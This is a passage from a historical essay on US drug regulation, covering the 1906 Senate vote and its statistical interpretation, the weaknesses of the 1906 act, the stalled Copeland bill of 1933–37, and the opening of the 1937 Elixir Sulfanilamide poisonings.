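Nelson Aldrich, the Republican leader who had held up the previous bill, had to oppose this one openly, which he rarely did. In a one-minute speech he asked whether Congress should tell people what to eat and drink. Porter McCumber of North Dakota replied that the bill would let people buy the food they actually wanted. He also said that the public and many leading magazines were demanding action, and estimated that 95 per cent of patent medicines were frauds. Hernando Money of Mississippi offered a milder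 substitute that the secretary of the National Food Manufacturers' Association had drafted. Three hundred manufacturers approved of the substitute, which left out patent medicines.

On 21 February 1906 Heyburn had a resolution from the American Medical Association read to the Senate, supporting the bill on behalf of 135,000 physicians in 2,000 counties. The Senate passed the bill that day by 63 votes to 4, with 22 senators not voting, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The four who voted no were all Southerners (Tillman of South Carolina, Bailey of Texas, Bacon of Georgia and Foster of Louisiana), and they objected that the Constitution left such matters to the states. According to EBSCO, Aldrich had let the bill come to a vote because he saw that public opinion had changed.

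### What *The Jungle* could have influenced

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described diseased cattle and filthy conditions in Chicago's meat-packing plants, came out as a book in February 1906, at most three weeks before the Senate voted. By the time of the vote, Roosevelt had been asking for the law for more than two months, and the Senate had been debating it for six weeks. Albert Beveridge of Indiana, the senator who took up the book's cause, read it in March. These dates do not fit the simple story that the novel brought about the law, though popular accounts usually give it the credit. U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The Pure Food and Drug Act*, for example, attributes the law to public outrage at the book.

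Senators could have known some of the novel's contents earlier, because a socialist paper, *Appeal to Reason*, had serialised it, and in April 1905 *Collier's* had run an article in which Sinclair asked whether Chicago's meat was clean. But the book that shocked the general public could have had little effect on the Senate vote of 21 February.

Roosevelt sent two investigators to Chicago, James Reynolds and Charles Neill, because he feared that the Department of Agriculture would whitewash its own inspectors. On 25 May 1906 Senator Beveridge attached a meat inspection scheme to the department's spending bill. The packers sent Roosevelt more than a thousand telegrams asking him not to publish the investigators' report, but on 4 June he sent the first part of it to the House. Meat sales fell by more than half, and European customers began to turn away. The packers then changed sides because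 they believed that only government inspection could restore public confidence. The largest vaccine makers had wanted federal inspection in 1902 for much the same reason. The packers insisted that the government pay for inspection, and Congress agreed to spend three million dollars a year.

The food and drug bill had meanwhile sat in the House for four months. The House had passed similar bills in each of the two previous Congresses, the second time by 201 votes to 68, so the question was whether its leaders would allow a vote. FDA's *The Long Struggle for the Law* describes them as apparently determined to let the bill die until Roosevelt, during the meat crisis, called in the Speaker and insisted on a vote. The House debated the bill from 21 to 23 June and passed its own version by 241 votes to 17. Both houses agreed on a final text on 29 June, and Roosevelt signed it the next day along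 with the meat inspection law.

*The Jungle* therefore probably helped the bill reach the floor of the House, and it led directly to the meat inspection law. The FDA's history calls the meat scandal a catastrophe, but it was an odd one for a drug law. It concerned filth and had nothing to do with medicine, and neither Sinclair's novel nor the investigators' report produced a list of identified victims. The scandal could help drug regulation because the bill covered both food and medicines, the combination that had made earlier bills so hard to pass.

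### What the act required of medicines

The act settled the old argument over what counted as a drug in the reformers' favor. Its definition covered medicines listed in two official books, the *United States Pharmacopoeia* and the *National Formulary*, and any substance intended to cure, relieve or prevent disease (Lehnhard, *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, 1973), so Peruna was now legally a drug. The act banned trade between states in adulterated or misbranded drugs.

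A drug was adulterated if it failed to meet a standard. One sold under a name listed in either of the two official books had to match that book's tests of strength, quality and purity, unless the container plainly stated a different standard. A druggist could sell a tincture at half the official strength if the bottle said so. A medicine listed in neither book only had to meet the standard its maker claimed, so the act set no outside standard for the contents of Peruna.

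Misbranding covered false or misleading statements about a drug's contents, a false place of origin, imitation of another product and refilled packages. Under the law, reproduced in the National Archives' *Pure Food and Drug Act* (1906), a drug was also misbranded if its label failed to state the quantity or proportion of any alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, eucaine, chloroform, cannabis, chloral hydrate or acetanilide, or of anything derived from them. The list included ingredients of products that Adams had attacked, so buyers would see the alcohol in Peruna, the morphine in soothing syrup and the acetanilide in headache powders.

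This part of the act was nearly lost, because the Senate's bill had no such clause on narcotics. James Mann, who managed the House debate, said that many people had written to demand the Senate version, mistakenly believing that it was the one that covered narcotics. He hinted that the Proprietary Association had spread the confusion. If the House had accepted the Senate version, makers could have gone on selling opium and cocaine without mentioning them. The conference committee kept the clause but dropped another House provision, which would have let officials fix standards for food.

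The Bureau of Chemistry examined samples, the government could seize offending goods, and courts could fine or imprison offenders, but only after a product had gone on sale. Makers needed no licence and did not have to test their medicines or show that they worked. The vaccine law of 1902 had been stricter on this point, since it required makers to pass inspection before selling anything.

The act also left dangerous medicines on the market as long as their labels were accurate. A baby syrup could contain as much morphine as before if the label gave the amount, even though the act treated any confectionery containing a narcotic or alcoholic spirits as adulterated and banned it from interstate trade. A headache powder could still contain a fatal quantity of acetanilide, a word most buyers did not understand.

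Makers did not have to disclose the rest of their formulas. The act covered labels but not newspaper advertisements, and it did not apply to cosmetics. According to FDA Consumer's *The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981), the law had no general rules to guide manufacturers and did not require them to state a package's weight. It was unclear whether the ban on false statements covered claims to cure a disease, and the courts later ruled that it did not.

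The drafters assumed that sensible people would avoid a risk once they read about it on a label. Some businesses that had fought the bill congratulated themselves on how mild it was. Wiley thought the act was rather good for a first attempt and expected Congress to fix its weaknesses soon.

### Did the magazines change senators' votes?

Law and Libecap tested this statistically. They found one Senate roll call from before the magazine articles and one from after. In the first, in 1903, the Senate refused by 32 votes to 28 to take up a similar bill. The second was the vote of 21 February 1906.

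They analysed each vote with a probit model, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several characteristics at once. The model multiplies each characteristic, such as the value per person of the patent medicines made in the senator's state, by a number called a coefficient, and adds up the results to give each senator a score. It then converts the score into a probability of voting yes. A score of 0 means 50 per cent, 1 about 84 per cent and −1 about 16 per cent. The probit estimates are the coefficients that make the actual votes most likely. A negative coefficient means that senators from states with more of a characteristic were less likely to vote yes, other things being equal.

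Every estimate has a standard error, which measures how far it could be off by chance. Researchers usually call a coefficient statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, because chance alone would rarely produce such a result if the true figure were zero. The table gives the main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets and an asterisk on those significant at the 5 per cent level.

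| Characteristic | 1903 vote | 1906 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Patent medicine output per person | −0.73 (0.31)* | −0.20 (0.22) |
| Dues paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, relative to population | 1.30 (0.95) | 3.87 (1.34)* |
| Doctors per 1,000 people | 0.14 (0.39) | 0.63 (0.37) |
| State that made straight whiskey | 2.23 (0.62)* | 1.94 (0.71)* |
| Republican senator | 0.51 (0.76) | 1.89 (1.01) |

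In 1903 senators from states with large patent medicine industries were clearly less likely to support the bill, and the strength of the temperance movement made no clear difference. In 1906 only the strength of the temperance movement made a clear difference, and it increased support. Law and Libecap's figures imply that moving from an average state to one with a fairly large medicine industry (one standard deviation, or 84 cents more output per person) lowered a senator's chance of voting yes by about 12 percentage points in 1903 and 3 in 1906. A similar increase in temperance dues raised it by about 5 points in 1903 and 15 in 1906. Law and Libecap conclude that the articles roused consumers and made it politically risky for senators to keep protecting the medicine makers.

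The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A coefficient that is significant in one year and not in the other has not necessarily changed by a significant amount, so the test should be on the difference between the two. If the two votes are treated as independent samples, the difference is 0.53 for patent medicines, with a standard error of about 0.38, and 2.57 for temperance dues, with a standard error of about 1.64. Both differences are roughly one and a half times their standard errors, so chance could have produced either. This check is rough because many of the same senators sat in both years. That overlap probably makes the true standard errors smaller, and the change in temperance dues might pass a more exact test.

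Law and Libecap also seem to have counted absent senators as opponents. They report that 0.71 of senators voted yes in 1906, but the vote was 63 to 4, a yes rate of 0.94. The rate falls to 0.71 only if the 22 absent senators are added to the total. For 1903 they report 0.32, which is 28 yes votes out of about 88 senators, but 28 out of the 60 votes cast is 0.47. The Republican coefficient confirms that they counted absent senators as opponents in 1906. All four recorded opponents were Democrats, so every Republican who voted chose yes. A probit model cannot produce a finite coefficient for a characteristic that guarantees the outcome, yet Law and Libecap report one of 1.89.

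Some senators may have stayed away as a quiet form of opposition, since the bill had become dangerous to oppose openly, but senators also miss votes because they are ill or travelling. Because 22 of the 26 supposed opponents were absent, the 1906 estimates mainly distinguish senators who voted yes from senators who did not attend. The temperance result may mean that senators from strong temperance states made sure to attend. That would still suggest pressure from voters, but not that anyone had changed sides.

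The two votes differed in other ways too. The 1903 vote was on whether to debate a bill, and the 1906 vote was on whether to pass one. The later bill handled liquor differently and had no narcotics clause, so whiskey blenders and medicine makers may have had less to fear from it. Roosevelt had also endorsed the later bill. Law and Libecap attribute the larger Republican coefficient to his influence, which they explain by his efforts after *The Jungle* appeared. Most of those efforts came after the Senate had voted, so his message of December 1905 is a better explanation. With only two votes, no statistical method can separate the president's support from the magazines' influence, because both came within the same few months.

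The estimates are more useful for understanding the producers' role. Senators from the straight whiskey states favored the bill in both years, before and after the articles, which fits the view that their distillers wanted to use it against the blenders. The coefficient for doctors rose but was not statistically significant at the usual level even in 1906, so it adds little to the direct evidence of the American Medical Association's lobbying.

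The vote counts are better evidence of a change in the Senate than the coefficients. Thirty-two senators voted against even discussing the bill in 1903, and four voted against passing it in 1906. Between those votes, the makers' methods had become public, doctors and clubwomen had written to Congress in large numbers, and Aldrich, who had stopped the earlier bill, had decided not to stop this one.

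## 1907 to 1937: a weak law, deaths that changed nothing and a stalled bill

The Food and Drugs Act took effect at the start of 1907. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018) calls its first decade a success by almost any measure, because honest manufacturers could compete on fairer terms and buyers gained confidence in what they bought. The act did less about patent medicines. It required labels to disclose alcohol, opium and a few other drugs, but the courts still had to decide whether a label could promise a cancer cure.

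### Cancer cures in the Supreme Court

The test case concerned a Missouri seller named Johnson and his "Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", which included Cancerine tablets and a blood purifier. The labels read "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". Federal prosecutors charged Johnson with shipping misbranded drugs to Washington, D.C., alleging that the products were worthless and that he knew it. His lawyers argued that a promise of a cure was an opinion about the future, on which schools of medicine disagreed. The trial judge threw out the indictment.

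The government appealed. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the labels were misleading but held, by six votes to three, that the act did not cover that kind of falsehood. The act condemned any false statement "regarding such article, or the ingredients or substances contained therein". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes took the second half of that phrase to mean what was in the bottle, and read the first half the same way. The other offences in the section, such as selling one drug under another's name, also concerned a product's identity.

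Holmes based his reading partly on how the act worked. It punished shippers even for honest mistakes, which seemed natural to him for a wrong ingredient but unlikely for "mistaken praise". It also left the finding of misbranding to the Bureau of Chemistry, whose chemists could identify an ingredient but had no special knowledge of its medical effects. Holmes allowed that the label might have counted as a false statement about the contents if prosecutors had alleged that the bottles held only water.

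Charles Evans Hughes answered in dissent that Congress had already considered this question. The Senate had passed a version that covered only statements about a medicine's ingredients, and the final text broadened it by adding the words "such article, or". Hughes agreed that the act did not cover honest differences of medical opinion, but he thought that calling a worthless product a cure was a false statement of fact. He also pointed to nearly thirty earlier cases in which sellers had pleaded guilty or had not contested a seizure. Those who pleaded guilty included the sellers of Gowan's Pneumonia Cure, Sure Thing Tonic and Cancerine.

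Hughes's account of the drafting is hard to reconcile with Holmes's reading, and the guilty pleas suggest that many sellers had understood the act as Hughes did. After the ruling, a patent medicine maker that disclosed the drugs listed in the act and met its own standard for the contents could claim almost any cure on its label.

### The Sherley Amendment and the Banbar trial

Congress responded within fifteen months with the Sherley Amendment of August 1912, which made a drug misbranded if its label carried a "false and fraudulent" claim about its curative effect. Fraud involves an intent to deceive, as Lehnhard explains, so prosecutors had to prove what the seller believed as well as what the medicine did.

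The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915), which arose from the seizure of a patent medicine. According to Fisher's 1933 legal analysis, *The Proposed Food and Drugs Act*, the amendment also covered circulars inside the package. But it banned only claims that were "false and fraudulent," so prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. A seller who sincerely believed in a useless tonic did not risk conviction. Sellers could now use testimonials as evidence of sincerity, even though testimonials were poor evidence that a medicine worked.

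Leo Banks Barlett of Pittsburgh sold Banbar, an extract of the horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes, which doctors had been treating with insulin since the early 1920s. Horsetail is harmless in itself, but David Cavers pointed out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that a diabetic who took it in place of insulin would die as surely as if it were poison. Cavers, a law professor, helped draft the bill that eventually replaced the 1906 act, and he admitted in his account, published in 1939, that he was a biased judge.

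The government prosecuted Barlett under the Sherley Amendment. To convict him, the jury had to find that Banbar did not treat diabetes, which any competent physician could explain, and that Barlett had meant to deceive his customers. It found him not guilty, according to the official case record, the National Library of Medicine's *Alleged misbranding of Banbar* (1934), and Banbar remained legal. Jurors could have accepted all the medical evidence and still acquitted him if they thought he might be sincere.

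The act also covered only the package. Crazy Water Crystals consisted of Glauber's salt, a strong laxative, and one physician called the product "wonderfully effective in rupturing the appendix". Its maker had claimed that it treated diabetes and liver disease. According to Junod, the proprietor lost in court at least thirteen times and then moved the claims to radio, where announcers recommended the crystals for high blood pressure, arthritis and kidney trouble. The FDA could do nothing about the broadcasts, because the label described the crystals only as a natural combination of minerals.

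### The doctors' private regulator

Meanwhile, the American Medical Association (AMA) had been regulating part of the medicine trade privately. Its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry began by advising the editor of the association's journal on which advertisements to accept. Morris Fishbein, the editor in 1933, described the system that grew out of this in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*. When a company wanted to advertise a medicine to doctors, the Council examined it, and an AMA laboratory checked that the contents matched the maker's description. According to Fishbein, only products of known composition and established merit passed. The Council listed them in a yearly book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, and their makers could then advertise them in the AMA's publications and put the Council's seal on them. Makers paid nothing for the examination, because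 income from the publications covered the cost.

The Council was stricter than federal law in that it judged a medicine's merit before approving it. But it could only withhold the seal and the advertising space, so a company could go on selling a rejected product. The Council did not cover patent medicines, because their makers sold them directly to the public.

The AMA used publicity against those makers. Cramp, in *The Work of the Bureau of Investigation*, describes a separate AMA office that he directed, which investigated patent medicines and had distributed more than two million pamphlets by 1933. Thousands of people wrote to it every year, and city, state and federal officials forwarded inquiries they could not answer. Cramp thought this work properly belonged to the state, but said politics made it nearly impossible for health agencies to tell unpleasant truths about large businesses.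 Makers sued the association for libel and demanded many millions of dollars in total, but only two of the suits had come to trial. A patent medicine company won one cent in one of them, and the jury in the other decided that the AMA had been right to call the seller of a cancer cure a quack.

The Council's dependence on advertising was also a weakness. Until the 1920s the drug industry was one of the AMA's bitterest enemies, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, which draws on the historian Peter Swenson. After Fishbein became editor in 1924, drug advertising paid a growing share of the association's expenses, and the seals went to products advertised in its journal. The Council could still have judged each drug fairly, but the association now had a financial interest in good relations with the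 firms whose drugs it judged.

### Injuries outside the law

Several products caused serious harm in the early 1930s but did not lead to a general drug law. The worst episode involved Jamaica ginger, a medicine with so much alcohol that people drank it as liquor during Prohibition. In 1930 batches adulterated with an industrial chemical paralysed thousands of people, many of them poor. The 1906 act already banned adulteration, so the poisoning looked more like a crime to prosecute than a gap in the law. The victims also got less sympathy than children would have, because many of them had been drinking to evade Prohibition.

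Radithor was a tonic of radium dissolved in water. It was legal because its label accurately said that it contained radium. According to FDA's *Part II*, the agency's short history of the 1938 law, Radithor condemned its users to a slow and painful death. The best-known of them was Eben Byers, a wealthy industrialist and amateur golfer who died in 1932.

Dinitrophenol, which people began taking in 1933 to lose weight, speeds up the body's metabolism. It caused cataracts, and some users died of overheating. Arthur Kallet, a consumer campaigner of the time, recalled in FDA's *Arthur Kallet Interview* (1968) that the 1906 act did not cover medicines for conditions such as obesity, because they were not intended for a disease.

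The law did not cover cosmetics either. The eyelash dye Lash-Lure injured the eyes of a number of women, and the FDA history records one confirmed case of permanent blindness. In early 1934, *Drugs on the Market*, an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, described young girls going blind from eyelash products as if such cases were common.

These cases did not cause a single scandal like the one in St. Louis in 1901, when one contaminated product killed thirteen children within weeks. Radium killed slowly, and each of these products exposed a different weakness in the law, so a measure aimed at one would have missed the others. Unlike the vaccine makers in 1902, the leading manufacturers had no business reason to want a law. The injuries became useful to reformers only after 1933, when a bill addressed several of the gaps at once.

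### The bill that Tugwell began

Harvey Wiley was widely revered, and according to Junod, few officials were willing to criticise his 1906 act until he died in 1930. Kallet blamed the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, for concealing how bad things were, but conceded that Campbell had achieved a surprising amount despite a budget of about a million dollars and pressure from members of Congress to go easy on local firms.

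Consumer campaigners drew attention to the gaps instead. In 1927 Stuart Chase and Frederick Schlink published *Your Money's Worth*, and Schlink later set up Consumers' Research, which tested products for its subscribers. Kallet, an engineer on its board, wrote *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* (1933) with Schlink. The best-selling book, whose title referred to the American public, described dangers in everyday foods, drugs and cosmetics. Cavers credits it above all with making the law's failings widely known.

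One reader was Rexford Tugwell, an economist who advised Franklin Roosevelt and became Assistant Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. Cavers writes that Tugwell asked Campbell whether the criticisms were correct. In Junod's version, Campbell came to see Tugwell about a letter on lead arsenate, an insecticide that left residues on fruit, and went on to describe the act's other faults. Tugwell got the president's approval for a new law, and drafting began in late March. Most of the drafters were FDA officials and Department of Agriculture lawyers. Three outside lawyers, including Cavers, advised them.

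Cavers describes the FDA as a policing organisation that acted after the event, and the drafters' instructions were to keep it that way. Checking products before sale did come up. Charles Jackson, the historian who interviewed Kallet, had found evidence that an early draft required makers to register new drugs, and that the drafters dropped the clause when members of Congress told them it would not pass. Kallet said Consumers' Research wanted the government to go further, by licensing manufacturers and approving proprietary products for safety and effectiveness before they went on sale. Cavers doubted that Congress would have accepted a general licensing system, or that officials yet had the science to run one.

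The bill that emerged, S. 1944, was still ambitious, covering cosmetics and advertising as well as food and drugs. It counted a label or advertisement as false if it was untrue "in any particular" or misled "by ambiguity or inference", whatever the seller believed, so sincerity would not have protected Banbar. It also counted as false any advertisement to the public that claimed a drug had an effect on any of 36 listed diseases. The bill would have let the Secretary of Agriculture set legal limits for poisons in food and establish grades of food quality.

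Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician and former city health commissioner, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933. He later admitted that he had not read all of it. The drafters had met drug and food trade representatives in April without showing them any text, because they wanted a bill before the session ended. Cavers came to regard the secrecy as a mistake because it aroused suspicion that the drafters could never fully dispel.

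### How the industries narrowed the bill

Cavers thought that the food, drug and cosmetic industries together were strong enough to defeat any bill but afraid to use their full strength. Their sales depended on public goodwill built through years of advertising, and a company that defeated a consumer protection bill might convince the public that it had something to hide. The reformers would also return with another bill. The industries' best course was therefore to accept a law and make sure it required as little change as possible.

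At the first hearings, in December 1933, industry witnesses often agreed that the old act needed amending, but argued that a few amendments would do and that a new law would throw away 27 years of court decisions. They attacked the definition of false advertising as too vague, although the drafters had closely paraphrased a 1924 Supreme Court decision. They also said the bill would make the Secretary of Agriculture a "Czar" and take away the public's right to treat its own ailments. An article in *Good Housekeeping* suggested that people might need a prescription for aspirin, while admitting that the bill did not say so.

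Trade lawyers also wrote rival bills. The National Drug Trade Conference drafted one that Cavers considered the worst of them. The food and drug lawyer Charles Wesley Dunn wrote a better one, which was therefore a greater threat to Copeland's bill. In 1935 James Hoge, counsel for the Proprietary Association, wrote a third. Iasilli (1939) argues in *Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* that the rival bills' backers hoped at least to divert attention from Copeland's. Copeland and the drafters gave way on many points, partly because they feared that Congress would pass one of the rivals instead.

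| Bill | Introduced | Notable changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1944 | June 1933 | The original draft | Replaced after the December hearings |
| S. 2000 | January 1934 | Expert committees had to approve many of the Secretary's regulations | Replaced after many further amendments |
| S. 2800 | Early 1934 | No system of several quality grades for each food | One hour of Senate debate in May 1934, with no vote |
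| S. 5 | January 1935 | Senate limited seizures; House gave advertising to the Federal Trade Commission | Passed by both houses in different forms, then lost in June 1936 |
| S. 5 (reused number) | January 1937 | Less severe limit on seizures | Passed by the Senate on 9 March 1937 |

Some of the changes corrected drafting faults and were not concessions to industry. Cavers also thought the original list of 36 diseases was longer than necessary. The versions the Senate passed in 1935 and 1937 kept only six entries, including cancer, tuberculosis and venereal diseases.

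### The "Chamber of Horrors" and the silent press

Federal law forbade government agencies to spend public money lobbying Congress on pending bills. The FDA could still show how the existing law worked, so it assembled an exhibition of products that it could act against only with difficulty or not at all. These included Banbar, Lash-Lure, Radithor, deceptively packaged food and the Wilhide Exhaler, which its maker falsely claimed would cure tuberculosis. Eleanor Roosevelt visited, and a reporter who came with her called the exhibit the "American Chamber of Horrors". Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter whom the FDA had hired to explain the law's failings to the public, used the name for a book in 1936.

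Manufacturers' furious complaints brought the exhibit much of its fame. Women's organisations and consumer publications made good use of it, but Kallet doubted that it had any effect on millions of people.

Most of those people could have learned about the bill only from newspapers and magazines. Cavers found only one front-page story about it in *The New York Times* in five years, and that story was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. When a House subcommittee held twelve days of lively hearings in 1935, the paper ran six stories on inside pages, filling about three columns in total. Large-circulation magazines, which had led the campaign in 1905, were silent or hostile. The three newspapers that consistently supported the bill were the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, the *Christian Science Monitor* and the *Emporia Gazette*. The *Gazette*'s editor was William Allen White, to whom Frank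 Cheney had defended his advertising contracts thirty years earlier.

Cavers and Kallet both blamed advertising revenue. Publishers objected above all to the quality grades. If a tin of peas carried an official grade, shoppers might pay less attention to the brand, and the canner would have less reason to advertise it. The main witness against the grades in December 1933 represented magazine publishers, not the food industry. After Copeland dropped the grades, a committee of the National Publishers Association, which represented 150 leading magazines, said it was satisfied with the provisions that concerned it, but news coverage did not improve.

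The medicine makers also produced publicity. James Rorty's *Our Master's Voice* (1934), a critical book about advertising, describes a Mr. Goudiss, who published a food magazine and promoted food products on the radio. The Proprietary Association sent out his speech against the bill as a press release. He had also signed an advertisement for a brand of milk of magnesia.

The evidence that the press deliberately kept silent is weaker than it was for 1905. Mark Sullivan had printed the contracts that punished newspapers for hostile articles, while Cavers and Kallet, who had both worked for stronger legislation, inferred a motive from what publishers stood to lose. Editors also had another reason to pass over the bill. Roosevelt had approved the project, and in March 1935 he asked Congress for a law that session, but he put banks and jobs first and never made the bill a priority. Cavers argued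 that no news boycott could have lasted if the president had given the bill even a good part of the support he gave to a dozen other New Deal laws. Kallet pointed out that hearings on other subjects received much more coverage, but either a boycott or Roosevelt's limited support could explain that.

### The women's organisations, the militants and the AMA

The national women's organisations kept working for the bill as it grew weaker. Many of the changes of 1934 disappointed their representatives, who responded by lobbying harder. Consumers' Research, which had criticised even the original bill as inadequate, called the revised one "emasculated". According to Cavers, many liberals believed this, gave up on the bill and did little to prevent the much more damaging amendments that followed.

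Kallet also demanded that Copeland step down as chairman, because Copeland was paid to give health talks on a radio program sponsored by Fleischmann's Yeast, whose advertising the bill would affect. This was a real conflict of interest, but Cavers believed that Copeland worked hard for the best law he could get, and noted that he could easily have sold out the public. By 1968 Kallet conceded that Copeland had sincerely wanted some kind of law, and that a different chairman might have been worse.

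Kallet still thought the women should have fought every concession and that a more militant campaign would have produced a better law, but he also thought the law would have been worse without the women. When asked, he said the militants could not take credit for any provision in the final act. On that evidence, the women achieved more by being patient than the militants did, although neither strategy stopped the Senate from weakening the bill.

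The AMA did far less than it had done in 1906, though many people assumed it was behind the bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Quackery* (1933), an editorial supporting the bill, said the association had worked for years to get such a law. The AMA sent no witness to the December 1933 hearings and only filed a brief complaining about the Secretary's power to make rules. In 1934 its representative, Dr. Woodward, denied that the association had written the bill or was the force behind it. Cavers remarked that the "tepidity" of Woodward's support proved him right. Fishbein had been no more enthusiastic in 1933, when he wrote that it was "conceivable" that the new legislation would give consumers the protection they needed.

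Kallet's explanation was that the AMA depended on income from drug advertising and was willing to attack patent medicines but not the firms that advertised to doctors. He agreed that it probably also feared government involvement in medicine, which it saw as a step toward compulsory health insurance. Kallet disliked the association, but the growth of its drug advertising after 1924 supports his view.

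### One seizure or many

If the FDA believed a product was dangerous or a gross fraud, it could ask courts to seize shipments in many places at once. The FDA valued these multiple seizures because they took a product off the shelves quickly, while a prosecution could take months. A manufacturer defending a tonic seized in ten cities might have to fight ten cases, often far from home. If the manufacturer did not contest a seizure, the court condemned the goods. The Proprietary Association led the campaign to limit this power. Its complaint had some merit, because a company could suffer heavy losses before any court had decided whether its label was false.

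Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, home of the Vick Chemical Company, proposed two amendments in 1935. One limited the FDA to a single seizure for misbranding unless the Secretary showed that the product was "imminently dangerous to health". The FDA could still make multiple seizures of adulterated goods, which under the bill included drugs that were dangerous when used as directed. Bailey's other amendment moved those drugs into the misbranding section so that the limit would apply to them.

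Together the amendments would have protected nearly all patent medicines. Few were adulterated, since they had to meet only their makers' own standards, and few were poisonous enough to count as imminently dangerous. The FDA could have seized only one shipment of Banbar and waited months for a verdict while diabetics went on buying the rest. Cavers also imagined an influenza epidemic in which makers flooded the market with useless cures and the FDA won its case only after the epidemic was over.

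Copeland argued passionately against the amendments, but no other senator spoke in his support. Bennett Clark of Missouri, the home state of Listerine's maker, supported Bailey. The Senate adopted the amendments by 44 votes to 29, with both parties divided. Another amendment let manufacturers move trials to their home districts, where neighbours rather than customers would sit on the jury. The Senate passed the weakened bill on 28 May 1935.

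### Who should police advertising

S. 1944 would have given the FDA control over advertisements for food, drugs and cosmetics. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress had set up in 1914 to prevent unfair competition, already had authority over advertising in general. It enforced that authority mainly by ordering companies to stop. A company that disobeyed faced a court order to stop, and it risked punishment only if it disobeyed the court as well. An advertiser could therefore run false claims until the FTC objected, then drop them and pay nothing beyond the cost of the case.

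In 1931 the Supreme Court weakened the FTC further in *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam*, which required it to prove that a false advertisement had injured competitors. If every maker of a useless remedy lied equally, it was hard to say which competitor had suffered. The commission reviewed more than 400,000 radio scripts in some years, but it had no scientific staff comparable to the FDA's. It often left alone advertising claims that the FDA had already forced off the labels of the same products.

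Most of the affected industries preferred the FTC at first. As Copeland softened the bill, publishers and many leading food and drug advertisers decided that only the FDA could control the worst companies. The Proprietary Association still preferred the FTC, which lobbied hard to keep its authority.

The dispute killed the bill in June 1936. The House passed a version that left advertising to the FTC, and negotiators from the two houses could not agree. Copeland offered a compromise that gave the FDA authority only over advertisements that affected health, and the Senate accepted it. When the House took it up late on 20 June, Representative McReynolds of Tennessee asked whether members wanted to hand enforcement to Tugwell or leave it with the FTC, where several former House members worked. Sam Rayburn, who was managing the majority's business, said that in 23 years he had never seen anyone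 lobby harder on a bill than the FTC commissioners had on this one. The House rejected the compromise 190 to 70.

Clarence Lea of California, who chaired the House committee responsible for Copeland's bill, then settled the question through another bill. Senator Burton Wheeler of Montana had sponsored it to free the FTC from the *Raladam* ruling, and Lea added provisions on food, drug and cosmetic advertising. Three members of his committee, who thought the FDA should regulate this advertising, at least wanted fines of up to 3,000 dollars for false advertisements, or 5,000 if the product was harmful. After consulting the FTC, Lea replied that this was "not the practical way to deal with business men". The House rejected the fines and passed the bill in January 1938, and Roosevelt signed it as the Wheeler-Lea Act on 21 March.

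The act let the FTC proceed against deceptive advertising without showing harm to competitors, and penalised advertisers who broke a final order. It made a first offence a crime only if the product could injure people or the advertiser intended to defraud them. Advertisers of harmless but useless remedies therefore had the same protection that the Sherley Amendment had given Banbar's seller.

Copeland's own bill had made little progress in the meantime. The Senate passed it again on 9 March 1937, after almost no general debate, with a limit on seizures that Cavers thought somewhat better than Bailey's. Copeland then put into the record a strong criticism of the bill by fourteen national women's organisations. The House took no action that year, and the bill was still in Lea's committee in the autumn, when patients who had taken a new liquid medicine began to die.

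## October 1937 to June 1938: Elixir Sulfanilamide and the safety requirement

The new medicine was a liquid form of sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs, which treat bacterial infections. In 1932 the German bacteriologist Gerhard Domagk found that prontosil protected mice against certain bacteria, and later researchers showed that sulfanilamide was its active ingredient. Nobody held a patent on sulfanilamide, so any firm could sell it, and several American manufacturers started in 1937. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* names Merck, Squibb and Eli Lilly among the companies that began making it after this discovery. Doctors prescribed it for throat infections, meningitis and gonorrhoea. According to Junod, it had saved the life of President Roosevelt's son.

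Some doctors thought people were adopting the drug too quickly, and medical journals published warnings. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP) reports that the FDA surveyed sulfanilamide makers in the summer of 1937 and drafted a plan for regulating the drug, but had not put it into effect when the deaths began. The warnings were about sulfanilamide itself, but the poison in the new medicine was the liquid it was dissolved in.

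### A drug dissolved in poison

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which other companies sold as tablets, capsules or powder. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance and approved it. From early September the company sent out 633 shipments of the raspberry-flavored liquid, 240 gallons in all, under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide.

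Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Patients stopped passing urine and suffered severe pain, vomiting and convulsions. The illness lasted one to three weeks, and doctors had no antidote. Several medical journals had already reported that the chemical could damage the kidneys, and a few animal tests would have confirmed it. The law did not require the company to run such tests or look up earlier ones.

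The label, which TIME printed in November 1937, recommended a starting dose of two or three teaspoonfuls every four hours, or two to three fluid ounces a day. About 72 per cent of the liquid was diethylene glycol. A four-year-old boy in Florida and a sixteen-month-old girl in Georgia each died after taking two ounces, the least that a patient following the label would take on the first day.

### How doctors found the cause

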